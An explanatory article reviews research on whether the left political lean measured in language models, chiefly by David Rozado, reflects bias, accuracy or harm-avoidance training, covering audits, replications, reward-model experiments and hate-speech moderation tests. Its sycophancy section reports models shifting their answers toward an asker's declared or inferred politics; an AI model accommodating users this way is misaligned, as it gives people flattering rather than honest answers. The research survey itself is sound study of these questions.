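# Is the left lean David Rozado measures in language models bias or accuracy?

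## What Rozado measured and how large the lean is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by predicting which words come next. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have questioned these models about politics much as pollsters question voters. The models' answers have mostly been left of centre. People disagree about why, and about whether anyone should object.

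David Rozado, an associate professor at Otago Polytechnic in Dunedin, New Zealand, has measured the left lean in language models since January 2023. He publishes in academic journals and through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York.

A *lean* is a measured tendency of a model's output towards one political side, whether or not that tendency is justified. *Bias*, the disputed word, means a lean, or an unequal treatment of two groups, that counts as a fault. A *factual question* is one that evidence can in principle settle, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A *normative question* requires a value judgement that evidence alone cannot supply, such as whether the death penalty is right. In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) drew this distinction with the same two examples, accepting that a chatbot may flatly deny that vaccines cause autism but objecting to its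 taking a side on the death penalty.

The lean has three competing explanations. It may be partisan bias, if the models have absorbed the political preferences of the people who wrote their training text or graded their answers. It may be accuracy, if the facts or expert consensus are closer to the left's position on many contested matters, so that a model that answers correctly will look left-wing. Or it may be a by-product of harm-avoidance, since companies train models not to insult or endanger people, and that caution may unintentionally produce left-sounding answers. All three could be partly true. The dispute is ongoing. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned that political bias in AI models threatens free speech, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Vance warns of political bias in AI models*. Four days later, the journalist Parker Molloy answered him in *The Right’s “Liberal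 Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026).

### The audits of 2023 to 2025

Rozado mainly uses political orientation tests, questionnaires that place whoever answers them on a political scale. In January 2023 he typed every question from 15 such tests into ChatGPT and entered its replies on the tests' websites. Fourteen tests classed the answers as left-leaning and one classed them as moderate. ChatGPT opposed the death penalty and supported abortion rights, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. When Rozado asked it directly about its politics, it mostly replied that it had none. The agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they cover much of the same ground and all measured a single product.

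Rozado's next study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), was far larger. It gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each, for 2,640 sittings. A conversational model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and is then trained further to answer users. Rozado gave the model each question separately, within randomly chosen neutral text that pressed for one of the permitted answers. GPT-3.5 then matched every reply to one of those answers, and it agreed with Rozado's own reading on 93% of a sample of 119 replies.

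Most tests put most models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to +10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions (negative means left) and −4.19 on social ones (negative means libertarian). The Nolan Test was the exception, placing most of the same models in the centre, and Rozado did not explain the discrepancy.

He also tested five base models, which have not been trained to talk to users, and they scored close to the centre. Rozado called this result inconclusive, so it doesn't establish that the lean comes from that training. The base models' replies fitted none of the permitted answers 42% of the time, against 11% for the conversational models, and the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of answers picked at random. Rozado thought they scored near the centre because contradictory answers cancelled out, not because the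 models held moderate views. He also cautioned against reading the study as evidence that companies put the lean in deliberately.

Earlier in 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues had likened political orientation tests to a spinning arrow, because a model's answers shift with the wording and because hardly any real users make a chatbot pick from a fixed list. Rozado replied in his 2024 paper that the results kept pointing in a similar direction, and that a model's score typically varied by only about 8% when it was given the same test again. He conceded that they had a point about the fixed list of answers.

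That concession shaped his third study. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, examined 20 conversational models by four methods, three of which work on free text. The most original of them borrows from research on newspapers. From speeches in the US Congress between 2010 and 2022 he drew 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and 1,000 with the opposite pattern ("illegal immigrants", "tax increases"). He had each model write policy recommendations on 27 topics and comments on 290 public figures, and counted the phrases. The score is a difference between two distances:

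score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more, so a negative score means that the model's phrasing is closer to the Democrats'. All 20 conversational models had negative scores. Rozado tried the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results matched outside ratings of the outlets' slant well (a correlation of 0.80). He also raised the possibility that Democrats' phrases are more common in everyday English. If so, politically neutral writing would also score as somewhat Democratic.

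GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the other free-text measures. It rated the policy recommendations of every conversational model as predominantly left-leaning, and rated the language about left-of-centre politicians, judges and journalists as more positive than the language about their right-of-centre counterparts. Conversational models also scored left of centre on three political orientation tests. Base models again scored near the centre on the tests, but they leaned slightly left on all the free-text measures.

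This agreement between methods is Rozado's best evidence that the lean exists, since the flaws of a multiple-choice quiz cannot explain a pattern in open-ended writing. But none of the four methods tests whether a recommendation was sound or whether a politician deserved the more positive description, so they cannot show whether the lean is bias or accuracy.

Rozado standardised the four scores and averaged them to rank the models. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b was the least slanted, followed by an early version of xAI's Grok. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth and GPT-4o seventeenth. Two other Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, came last. Even the best-placed models tilted moderately left, and Rozado warned that a different mix of methods might have produced a different order. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and Google's models did not stay in last place.

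### How much lean was left in 2026

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six newer chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments, and just one answer gave only right-leaning ones. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, which the social media platform Gab markets as a conservative alternative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

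A replication posted on the forum LessWrong traced much of this to the instructions the Post had sent with its questions. Those instructions limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, barred the first person, and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The replication reran the questions on two of the models, removing the instructions in stages. It then dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and kept only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left's answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right's.

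| Answers giving only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post test | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The headline figure of 80% mostly describes very short answers to a particular list of questions. Even the ban on a title seems to have affected the results, perhaps because the word "essay" prompts a one-sided argument, though the differences in the author's comparisons of that detail were within the margin of error.

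The 30-word limit cannot fully explain the lean, however. Gemini worked under the same limit and still included both sides. And if the limit only forced a choice, GPT-5.5 should have chosen the right's arguments about as often as the left's, but it chose them only once. Fringe questions account for some of that imbalance, because even most Republicans reject the supposedly right-wing answers to them. It is hard to say how much, because the author dropped those questions only from the long answers.

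The long answers also leaned left, but more mildly. The author had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, regrade them for subtler signs of preference. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% favoured the left's arguments at least somewhat, and 21.1% gave the right's arguments no substantive treatment. On the overall judgement, 67.4% of its answers were at least slightly left of centre, but only 10.5% of all its answers were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 was closer to even. It showed some leftward preference in 29.5% of its answers, all of which still gave right-leaning views real consideration. Overall, 81.1% of its answers were even-handed, 15.8% were centre-left and none were further left. The graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, although the author also checked a random subset by hand.

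Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) used human judges instead in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They took prompts from real Reddit posts on 20 disputed questions of policy and value, such as abortion and gun control, and showed the chatbots' answers to 7,434 Americans without revealing which model had written them. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, GPT 5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among people on the conservative side. Llama, Gemini and Claude had smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok was about even (0.61 and 0.60). When the researchers told GPT to argue the liberal side outright, approval split 0.75 to 0.47, so its default gap was a bit under half the gap that open advocacy produced. The direction varied by issue. On school vouchers, for instance, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more.

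These results count against a suggestion in *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a study of a single model, that the lean may be an artefact of multiple-choice formats. When given open-ended sentences to complete, that model produced balanced lists of perspectives. Other models have shown a lean in free text as well, first in Rozado's 2025 study and then in work by Stray and colleagues that used human judges. The lean also persists in questionnaires. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that larger conversational models land mainly in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, but cautions that this does not prove every model has a stable ideology.

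Another doubt about the questionnaires is that language models are prone to sycophancy, meaning that their answers drift towards the apparent views of whoever is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether this affects political audits. In April 2026 they gave six models the Political Compass, a Pew Research Center typology quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. If anything, the Political Compass understates the lean, because they counted 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones among its items, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything would score to the right.

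They then added one sentence before each question, in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. Without that sentence, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan Pew questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be conservative, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. It rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be progressive. By their measure of distance from each party's voters, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one.

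To explain the asymmetry, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models name the answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". The models chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the asker gave no identity, 87% when the asker declared themselves progressive, and 19% when the asker declared themselves conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary audit already hints at a left-leaning questioner, and that part of the measured lean comes from the models accommodating that person.

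Part of the shift may well be accommodation. But "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as a request to answer like one, and the researchers grant that some of the shift is probably plain obedience. They take it as a sign of accommodation that the models with the strongest initial lean moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). That correlation rests on six models, and obedience would produce it too, since a model that starts further left has further to move to reach a Republican's answers.

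The lean also didn't depend on the asker sounding academic. When the prompt described the asker as an "ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey, answers to the 30 most partisan questions moved right by only about 0.03 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Describing the asker as a student doing civics homework made practically no difference. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean under standard prompts is real, but they reject treating it as a fixed trait, because someone who has mentioned being a Republican may get quite different answers from the ones an auditor records.

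## The accuracy argument and Rozado's answer about questions of value

The accuracy argument has two premises. The first is that language models' answers mostly reflect the evidence and expert consensus, and the second is that this consensus is closer to the left's position on some disputed issues. Researchers can check both. The conclusion that a left-leaning score does not show bias also depends on the test questions, because an answer can be accurate only if the question has a correct answer.

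The economist Paul Krugman made the accuracy argument in *The Road to MechaHitler*, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". He was replying to Vance and others on the right who describe AI as a left-wing or even communist technology, and he doesn't mention Rozado. Krugman asked Google whether climate change is real and whether tax cuts pay for themselves. According to the AI summaries, climate change is real and humans are its main cause, while tax cuts "rarely, if ever" pay for themselves in full. Krugman thinks such answers sound left-wing to Republicans because their party has taken positions that contradict expert opinion. He claims only that models usually summarise informed views well on subjects like these, not that they reveal reality.

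The evidence supports the tax example. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked its panel of prominent academic economists whether a cut in federal income tax rates would raise total tax revenue within five years. Nobody agreed, and 71% disagreed. In a 2017 poll on Donald Trump's tax plan, two economists appeared to say that the cuts would pay for themselves. The Independent reported that both had misread the question. The panel was much less sure about growth. 35% agreed that a tax cut would raise GDP, 35% were uncertain and 8% disagreed. A model that flatly denied any effect on growth would be further left than the panel.

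Two examples picked by one side cannot show how often the evidence favours the left. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) made a broader count in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, starting from 10,490 published findings in leading economics and finance journals, each about the effect of one thing on another. Four language models, without seeing the results, labelled what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of the two sides in 878 of those, the interventionist side 57.7% of the time and the free-market side the rest. So the published evidence on contested economic questions is somewhat closer to what the left expects.

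Lee and colleagues then had 20 models predict the results. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured the market. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when it favoured the market. The gap was 20.2 percentage points in healthcare and only 1.0 in trade. The overall gap barely shrank, to 9.5 points, when the researchers compared findings of similar difficulty.

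Part of this gap may have nothing to do with politics. A model that doesn't know an answer does best to guess the more common one, and in these journals interventionist results are more common. The models predicted such results 59.5% of the time, close to the true share. A guesser with no political preference would therefore also do better on the interventionist findings, and matching for difficulty would not remove that advantage. But whatever the cause, the errors of 15 of the 20 models tilted towards intervention, and those errors can't be defended on grounds of accuracy.

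### What happened when researchers trained for truth

The closest thing to a direct experiment comes from *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). It studies reward models, which score a chatbot's draft answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Ordinary reward models learn from people's preferences between answers, so those people's politics could pass into the chatbot. Fulay and colleagues instead trained new reward models only to score correct statements above incorrect ones.

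The statements came from four collections: science questions, facts about people and things drawn from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by AI ("orangutans are great apes"). The researchers trained base models of three sizes on each collection and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times. To measure the lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the two sides' average scores.

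Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean appeared even though the researchers had removed political items from the training data before training. These items made up about 2% of the misconceptions collection and under 1% of the others. To check whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style, the researchers also trained a simple program that looks only at sequences of up to three words. Style may explain the lean for the AI-written facts, but it did not account for the results on the other three collections. A larger network could, however, pick up subtler differences in style than this program can.

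The experiment does not show that left-wing positions are more accurate, because many of the political statements are about what *should* happen. In one pair, the first statement is that the law should require paid family leave and the second is that employers should decide. Neither is true in the way that "orangutans are great apes" is true, so learning only to recognise truth would not lead a reward model to prefer one. The experiment does show that a lean on questions of value can emerge from training meant only to teach truth, without partisan graders, so such a lean need not come from activists at AI companies.

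The pattern across topics doesn't fit the accuracy argument well either. If the models had favoured the left because the evidence does, the lean should have been especially strong on climate change. But in the truth-trained models, the lean on climate was no stronger than the baseline, and the strongest lean was on labour unions. Right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation and the death penalty.

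Fulay and colleagues left the source of the lean open. The three existing reward models they tested, which had learned from human preferences, also leaned left, so the cause may lie in something both kinds share, such as the text that base models learn from. The title of a later paper that cites theirs, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), points to the pretraining stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training data of open-source models. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' stances (0.88). These findings can't show whether the text leans left because the evidence does or because of who writes it.

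### Accuracy on facts, neutrality on values

Rozado published an answer to the accuracy argument in 2023, before Krugman wrote his essay. He distinguished between vaccines and the death penalty, which amounts to a rule that models should be accurate on factual questions and neutral on normative ones. He also listed abortion, family values, immigration quotas, constitutional monarchy and gender roles as normative questions. He objected in particular to ChatGPT taking positions on such questions while describing itself as neutral.

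Rozado's answer works only if ChatGPT did take sides on questions of value. His summary of its test answers contains many positions, which are sorted below by how far evidence could settle each one.

| What could settle it | Positions ChatGPT took in January 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mostly values | Against the death penalty; for abortion rights, gay marriage, sexual liberation and legal marijuana; government should subsidise museums; people who refuse to work are entitled to unemployment benefits; postmodern abstract art is valuable |
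| Values and evidence together | For a minimum wage, more immigration, higher taxes on the wealthy and tighter regulation of corporations and the environment; free markets need constraints; military funding should fall; racial equality needs much more work |
| Mostly evidence, once someone defines the terms | Corporations exploit developing countries; white people benefit from privilege; moral behaviour does not require religion |

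Rozado's answer succeeds for the top row. Researchers can estimate how many museums would close without subsidies, but that doesn't settle whether taxpayers ought to keep them open. On the death penalty, a model should report the evidence about whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent. Someone who accepts all of that evidence can still believe that certain crimes deserve death, or that the state should never kill, and no expert consensus would make either view accurate.

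It is evidently possible to write balanced answers to such questions that both sides accept, at least for American users and the 20 disputed issues Stray and colleagues studied. They also showed people answers written to be balanced, and approval from the two sides then differed by less than 5% on average. This result counts against the objection that neutrality is impossible in practice because every way of framing an answer favours someone.

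The accuracy argument is strongest on questions of fact, where Rozado and Krugman agree more than their politics might suggest. By Rozado's own rule, a model should say that tax cuts do not usually pay for themselves, even if Republican politicians disagree. A political orientation test that gives the model a more left-wing score for that answer is at fault.

The minimum wage belongs in the middle row because the question has two parts. Whether a higher minimum reduces employment among low-skilled workers is an empirical question. When the Clark Center asked its panel about a federal minimum of $9 an hour, 34% agreed that it would make work noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find, 32% disagreed and 24% were uncertain. The second part is whether the policy is desirable. On whether its costs were small enough, compared with the benefits to workers who do find jobs, to make it so, 47%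 of the panel agreed and 11% disagreed.

So the economists split evenly on whether the harm would be noticeable, but clearly favoured the policy. Some of them may have expected a harm too small to matter, which is still a factual belief. But weighing higher pay for some workers against lost chances for others takes a value judgement, and economists have no special authority on values. A model's answer would be factually wrong if it included "economists agree no jobs would be lost", whereas reporting the split correctly and then recommending the increase would be taking a side on values. The evidence also depends on the size of the minimum wage. For a $15 minimum, Chicago Booth reported that nearly 40% of the panel were uncertain about the effect on unemployment.

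The question of tariffs also has a factual part and a value part. According to the Clark Center's *Tariffs and the Economy*, experts who answer the center's polls mostly believe that protectionism raises prices and slows growth, though they are often unsure by how much. Whether the higher prices are worth paying to save a factory town is a question of value. Tariffs also complicate the claim that the consensus is "nearer the left". Opposing them is the free-market position, which would count as right-wing on many economic scales, but in the United States it now also means disagreeing with a Republican president. The same accurate answer can therefore move a model's score to the right on a scale of economic doctrine and to the left on a scale of party loyalty.

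Krugman also makes a bolder claim, that nobody can make an AI agreeable to Trump's movement without making it "vile and insane". Rozado's 2023 brief describes a relevant experiment, in which he fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 354 right-leaning answers to test questions and 224 longer answers, drawing partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. The computing cost less than $300, and the resulting model, RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers on tests it had not trained on. This is good evidence that developers can cheaply move a model's stated values to the right. It's weaker evidence against Krugman's claim, because Rozado did not report whether the model still got its facts right, and Krugman could reply that the conservatism of Sowell and Scruton is not Trump's.

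### How far expert consensus depends on experts' politics

The accuracy argument treats expert consensus as a guide to the truth. Rozado raises a doubt about that when he discusses where the lean might come from. He notes that most people who work in universities and the news media are left of centre, and that their politics may shape what they write and hence what models learn. In his 2025 report, he conceded that such institutions supply only a minor part of the training text and that the source of the lean in base models remains unknown. But if experts' politics also influence their findings, a model could summarise the consensus faithfully and still pass on a slant.

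Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, looked for such an influence. They identified economists' politics from campaign donations and signed petitions, trained a program to predict those politics from the wording of academic articles, and compared the predictions with published estimates. Economists whom the program predicted to be liberal tended to report numbers that supported more government intervention, on subjects including the minimum wage. The effect on tax policy could be large, because the optimal top tax rate depends on how much top earners' taxable income shrinks as rates rise. Using the most right-wing author's estimate of this instead of the most left-wing author's lowers the optimal rate from 84% to 58%.

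Jelveh and colleagues say they cannot establish causality from this correlation. Economists may find what their politics lead them to expect, or adopt the politics that their findings seem to support. The range also doesn't undermine Krugman's example. Even 58% is well above the current top federal income tax rate of 37%, so cutting that rate would lose revenue on either estimate. Politics may influence how high economists think taxes could usefully go, even if it doesn't make them think that tax cuts pay for themselves.

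The weight a consensus deserves also depends on the field. Jelveh and colleagues cite an older count of voter registrations in California, which found 2.8 Democrats for every Republican in economics, 6.5 in political science and 44 in sociology. A left-leaning conclusion in economics has therefore had a better chance than one in sociology of being checked by someone who disagreed with its politics before it became the consensus. In an article for Columbia Business School, the same researchers wrote that they had found no evidence that journal editors' ideology determines what gets published, although they suspect that authors and peer reviewers in some fields share the same politics.

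A more recent dispute concerns immigration. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 71 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects, and teams that opposed it tended to find more negative ones, apparently because they chose different statistical models. In City Journal, the Manhattan Institute's magazine, Borjas and Breznau added that half of the participants wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones. They concluded that a scientific consensus can itself be biased.

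The finding depends heavily on one set of adjustments, which makes it poor support for a general distrust of experts. The raw averages for the two camps barely differed (0.014 and −0.019, on a scale where most estimates clustered around zero), and the gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that the adjustment contained a coding error that in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With those restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the critique, the effect also disappeared in 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis that Auspurg and Brüderl ran. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in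 *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the charge of a coding error is false, and they stand by their conclusions.

Experts also sometimes agree on things that their own side dislikes. In a poll described in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do Economists Think about the Minimum Wage?*, 74% of economists opposed a $15 minimum wage, although only 12% identified as Republicans. The institute campaigns for free markets and had reason to publicise that result, but it is hard to attribute the answers to left-wing politics. Jelveh and colleagues found the Chicago panel's members more Democratic than economists in general, which is a reason for caution when the panel splits narrowly. But that lean can hardly explain why no member thought a tax cut would raise revenue.

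### What Rozado's four methods can show

Rozado's rule requires separating facts from values, but none of the four methods in his 2025 report does so. Counting partisan phrases measures vocabulary, and a phrase like "gun violence" can appear in true or false sentences. Rozado measured tone towards public figures partly by asking models for "the most important facts to know about" a person, so the tone of an answer may just reflect the facts.

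The graded policy recommendations come closer to testing his rule, because a recommendation always involves a judgement about what government ought to do. But the grader recorded only each recommendation's political direction, not whether evidence or values produced it. The prompts also invited models to take positions. A typical prompt asked how the United States could refine its policies on a topic, and a model could stay neutral only by offering both sides' proposals.

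The political orientation tests mix factual and normative questions in a single score. Rozado has put models' answers in public repositories, so someone could fix this by sorting the questions and scoring the normative ones separately.

Models may also lean differently on concrete policy choices than on abstract principles. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared the two in Switzerland. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, 66 models landed to the left of the average member of parliament. When nine models read voting booklets and voted on referendums, the pattern was more centrist. This fits poorly with the accuracy argument, since evidence should matter more to a specific proposal than to a general principle. However, the comparison is rough because two of the models voted no on 83–94% of the referendums, regardless of the proposals'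 political direction.

Rozado has since accepted the main limitation. In *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page on the funding site Manifund, he grants that more favourable treatment of one side "may reflect reality rather than model defects". He now considers measures of tone, stance and political orientation the least conclusive kind of evidence, and at least three of his four methods from 2025 are of that kind. This weakens the inference from a left-leaning score to bias, but not his objection to ChatGPT's verdicts on abortion and the death penalty, because those questions have no factual answer.

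## Harm-avoidance and the unequal treatment of groups

Evidence can't prove a chatbot right about abortion or the death penalty, but its training might still explain why it sides with the left. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless, a process known as alignment. In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues that any model trained this way must lean left. Hagendorff cites Rozado among the researchers who treat the lean as a problem, and thinks they are in effect arguing against alignment.

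### Whether harmlessness requires a left lean

Hagendorff accepts that the lean exists and says that it seems to enter in the later stages of training, when developers reward harmless and honest answers. He writes that harmlessness in practice means preventing hate speech, harassment and exclusion, aims that progressives share. Honesty means following the evidence, which puts a model at odds with people who deny climate change or the efficacy of vaccines, views more common on the far right. Companies do not train models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. He concludes that a left lean is a predictable result of alignment, and that efforts to remove it would make models less harmless or less honest.

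The evidence for his account of when the lean appears is weak. He cites Rozado's 2024 paper, but Rozado called its comparison of base and conversational models inconclusive, and in Rozado's 2025 study base models already leaned slightly left when they wrote freely. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison, using 12 political scales to test the base and conversational versions of one small Llama model. The conversational version was 11% more liberal on average, but only about 3% more liberal when a single scale about sexism is excluded. The base model's answers were also erratic. It strongly agreed that the country needs a mighty leader to destroy "radical new ways", yet it got the most liberal score possible on a Pew scale.

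Hagendorff's argument from honesty is right about climate change and vaccines, but honesty can't settle a question of value. He also cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues that trained reward models to prefer true statements, and suggests that the models leaned left because they reflected the scientific consensus on subjects like climate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also leaned strongly left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

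Hagendorff's argument depends mostly on the claim about harm, which he supports with research on people and governments. He reports that liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, while manipulative tendencies are more common on the right. He also reports that left-leaning governments spend less on the military and reduce inequality, and that liberal government in the United States is associated with longer lives. These are mostly correlations, and he lists none that favour the right. Even if every one were causal, they would not determine which answers are harmless, because that also requires deciding what counts as harm and what causes it. People who oppose abortion believe that it kills a child, and people who support abortion rights believe that bans injure women, so both sides are trying to prevent harm. Similarly, cutting the military budget avoids harm only if it doesn't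 invite an attack.

Hagendorff's point about the missing conservative values is better founded, but it weakens his claim that the lean is inevitable. He grants that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness. If so, the lean follows from the values that developers chose, and they could choose others. Some aligned models already lean very little. Most of Claude Opus 4.8's long answers in the LessWrong replication were even-handed, and Neuman and colleagues found no measurable lean in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hagendorff names the makers of both models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as companies that build aligned models. A weaker version of his claim is still plausible, namely that training against insults and exclusion may push models somewhat to the left without anyone intending it.

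Two years before Hagendorff's paper, Rozado built RightWingGPT by fine-tuning an OpenAI model on right-leaning answers. He designed it to favour the traditional family, free markets, patriotism and military intervention, and to accept some loss of civil liberties in return for protection from crime and terrorism. Those aims include the loyalty and authority that Hagendorff finds missing from alignment. RightWingGPT shows that a developer can change a model's lean cheaply, but it doesn't refute Hagendorff's claim, which is about models that are also honest and harmless. To test that claim, someone would have to compare the model's responses to factual questions and dangerous requests before and after the fine-tuning, and Rozado reported no such comparison.

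### Political positions and prejudice

Neuman and colleagues defend the lean more modestly. They draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals and conservatives both value care and fairness, but conservatives give the other three more weight than liberals do. When the researchers asked seven chatbots to rank the five, all of them put care first and fairness second. The researchers acknowledge that chatbots are poor at explaining their own reasoning, so the rankings are weak evidence about how the models work. On the 12 political scales, the chatbots averaged 13% more liberal than a typical American, but that typical American's views were the chatbots' own estimates.

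More usefully, they distinguish bias, which they define as prejudiced or distorted judgement, from what they call epistemic differences. By the latter they mean judgements that emphasise different ethical and political principles, although the name suggests disagreement about evidence. By this standard, a chatbot that prefers stricter gun control is biased only if it is closed-minded or unfair towards people who disagree.

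Rozado would reject the first half of that, since he objects to chatbots taking any position on normative questions. But his other main answer meets the standard that Neuman and colleagues set. He reports that AI systems treat groups unequally when only the group changes, which is a sign of prejudice, not just of a political position.

### The moderation test of January 2023

Rozado tested the program OpenAI used to screen text for hateful content, which is separate from ChatGPT. Developers can use its results to block text or suspend a user's account. He combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insulting sentences, and repeated the set for each group, changing only the group's name. The program gave each sentence a hate score between 0 and 1.

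Insults to women scored higher than the same insults to men, insults to liberals higher than those to conservatives, and insults to Democrats higher than those to Republicans. Rozado reported that the choice of group accounted for 7.8% of all variation in the scores for gender, 6.6% for ideology and 2.4% for party. The gender figure corresponds to a moderate gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

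The ideology figure is harder to interpret because it covers eight labels, and their scores depended on wording as well as politics. For example, "right-wing people" scored higher than "leftists". But the left-wing label scored higher in all six matched pairs of political labels in Rozado's ranking, such as "left-wingers" and "right-wingers".

A defender of the system could reply that the same words do more harm to some groups than to others. An insult to a group that already faces violence or discrimination may encourage more of it, so a filter meant to reduce harm should be stricter about such insults. Rozado's ranking partly fits this defence, with disabled, Black, gay, Asian, transgender and Muslim people near the top and wealthy people last.

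Other results don't fit the harm-avoidance explanation. Rozado pointed out that Democrats are not a more vulnerable group than Republicans. Elderly people ranked below Christians and thin people, and poor people ranked below men. Native Americans ranked slightly below white people, and "non-disabled" people ranked above both. The last result suggests the system may have reacted to words common in abusive text, such as "disabled", without applying a consistent principle about who needs protection.

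A model can also treat parties unequally by accident. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) reports that in March 2026 ChatGPT warned users about links to the Republican fundraising platform WinRed but not about links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch.

### What later moderation studies found

OpenAI has replaced the system Rozado tested, but Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran a similar, larger test on seven systems, including a later one from OpenAI. They wrote 958,500 hateful sentences about 125 groups, again changing only the group's name. Average scores were 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender, but 0.60 for age, 0.58 for class and 0.56 for ideology. The broad ordering in Rozado's data has therefore lasted, and it isn't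 unique to OpenAI.

Part of that ordering may be accurate. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as disparagement based on protected characteristics such as race, gender and sexual orientation. A system that gives lower scores to insults about Democrats or the rich than to insults about protected groups is applying that definition correctly. But the definition can't justify a gap between women and men, or between Democrats and Republicans, because it treats gender as protected for both sexes and doesn't protect membership in either party.

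The later results don't show a uniform preference for the left. OpenAI's newer system gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.42 and the same sentences about Christians 0.81. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the sentences about Christians higher. But a religion and a political label aren't direct counterparts, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Rozado's pairs.

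Models' judgements about hate can also become partisan in either direction. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and had them classify the same material. With a left-wing persona, one model flagged 69.6% of the content aimed at liberals and 53.9% of the content aimed at conservatives. With a right-wing persona, the figures were 51.0% and 61.6%.

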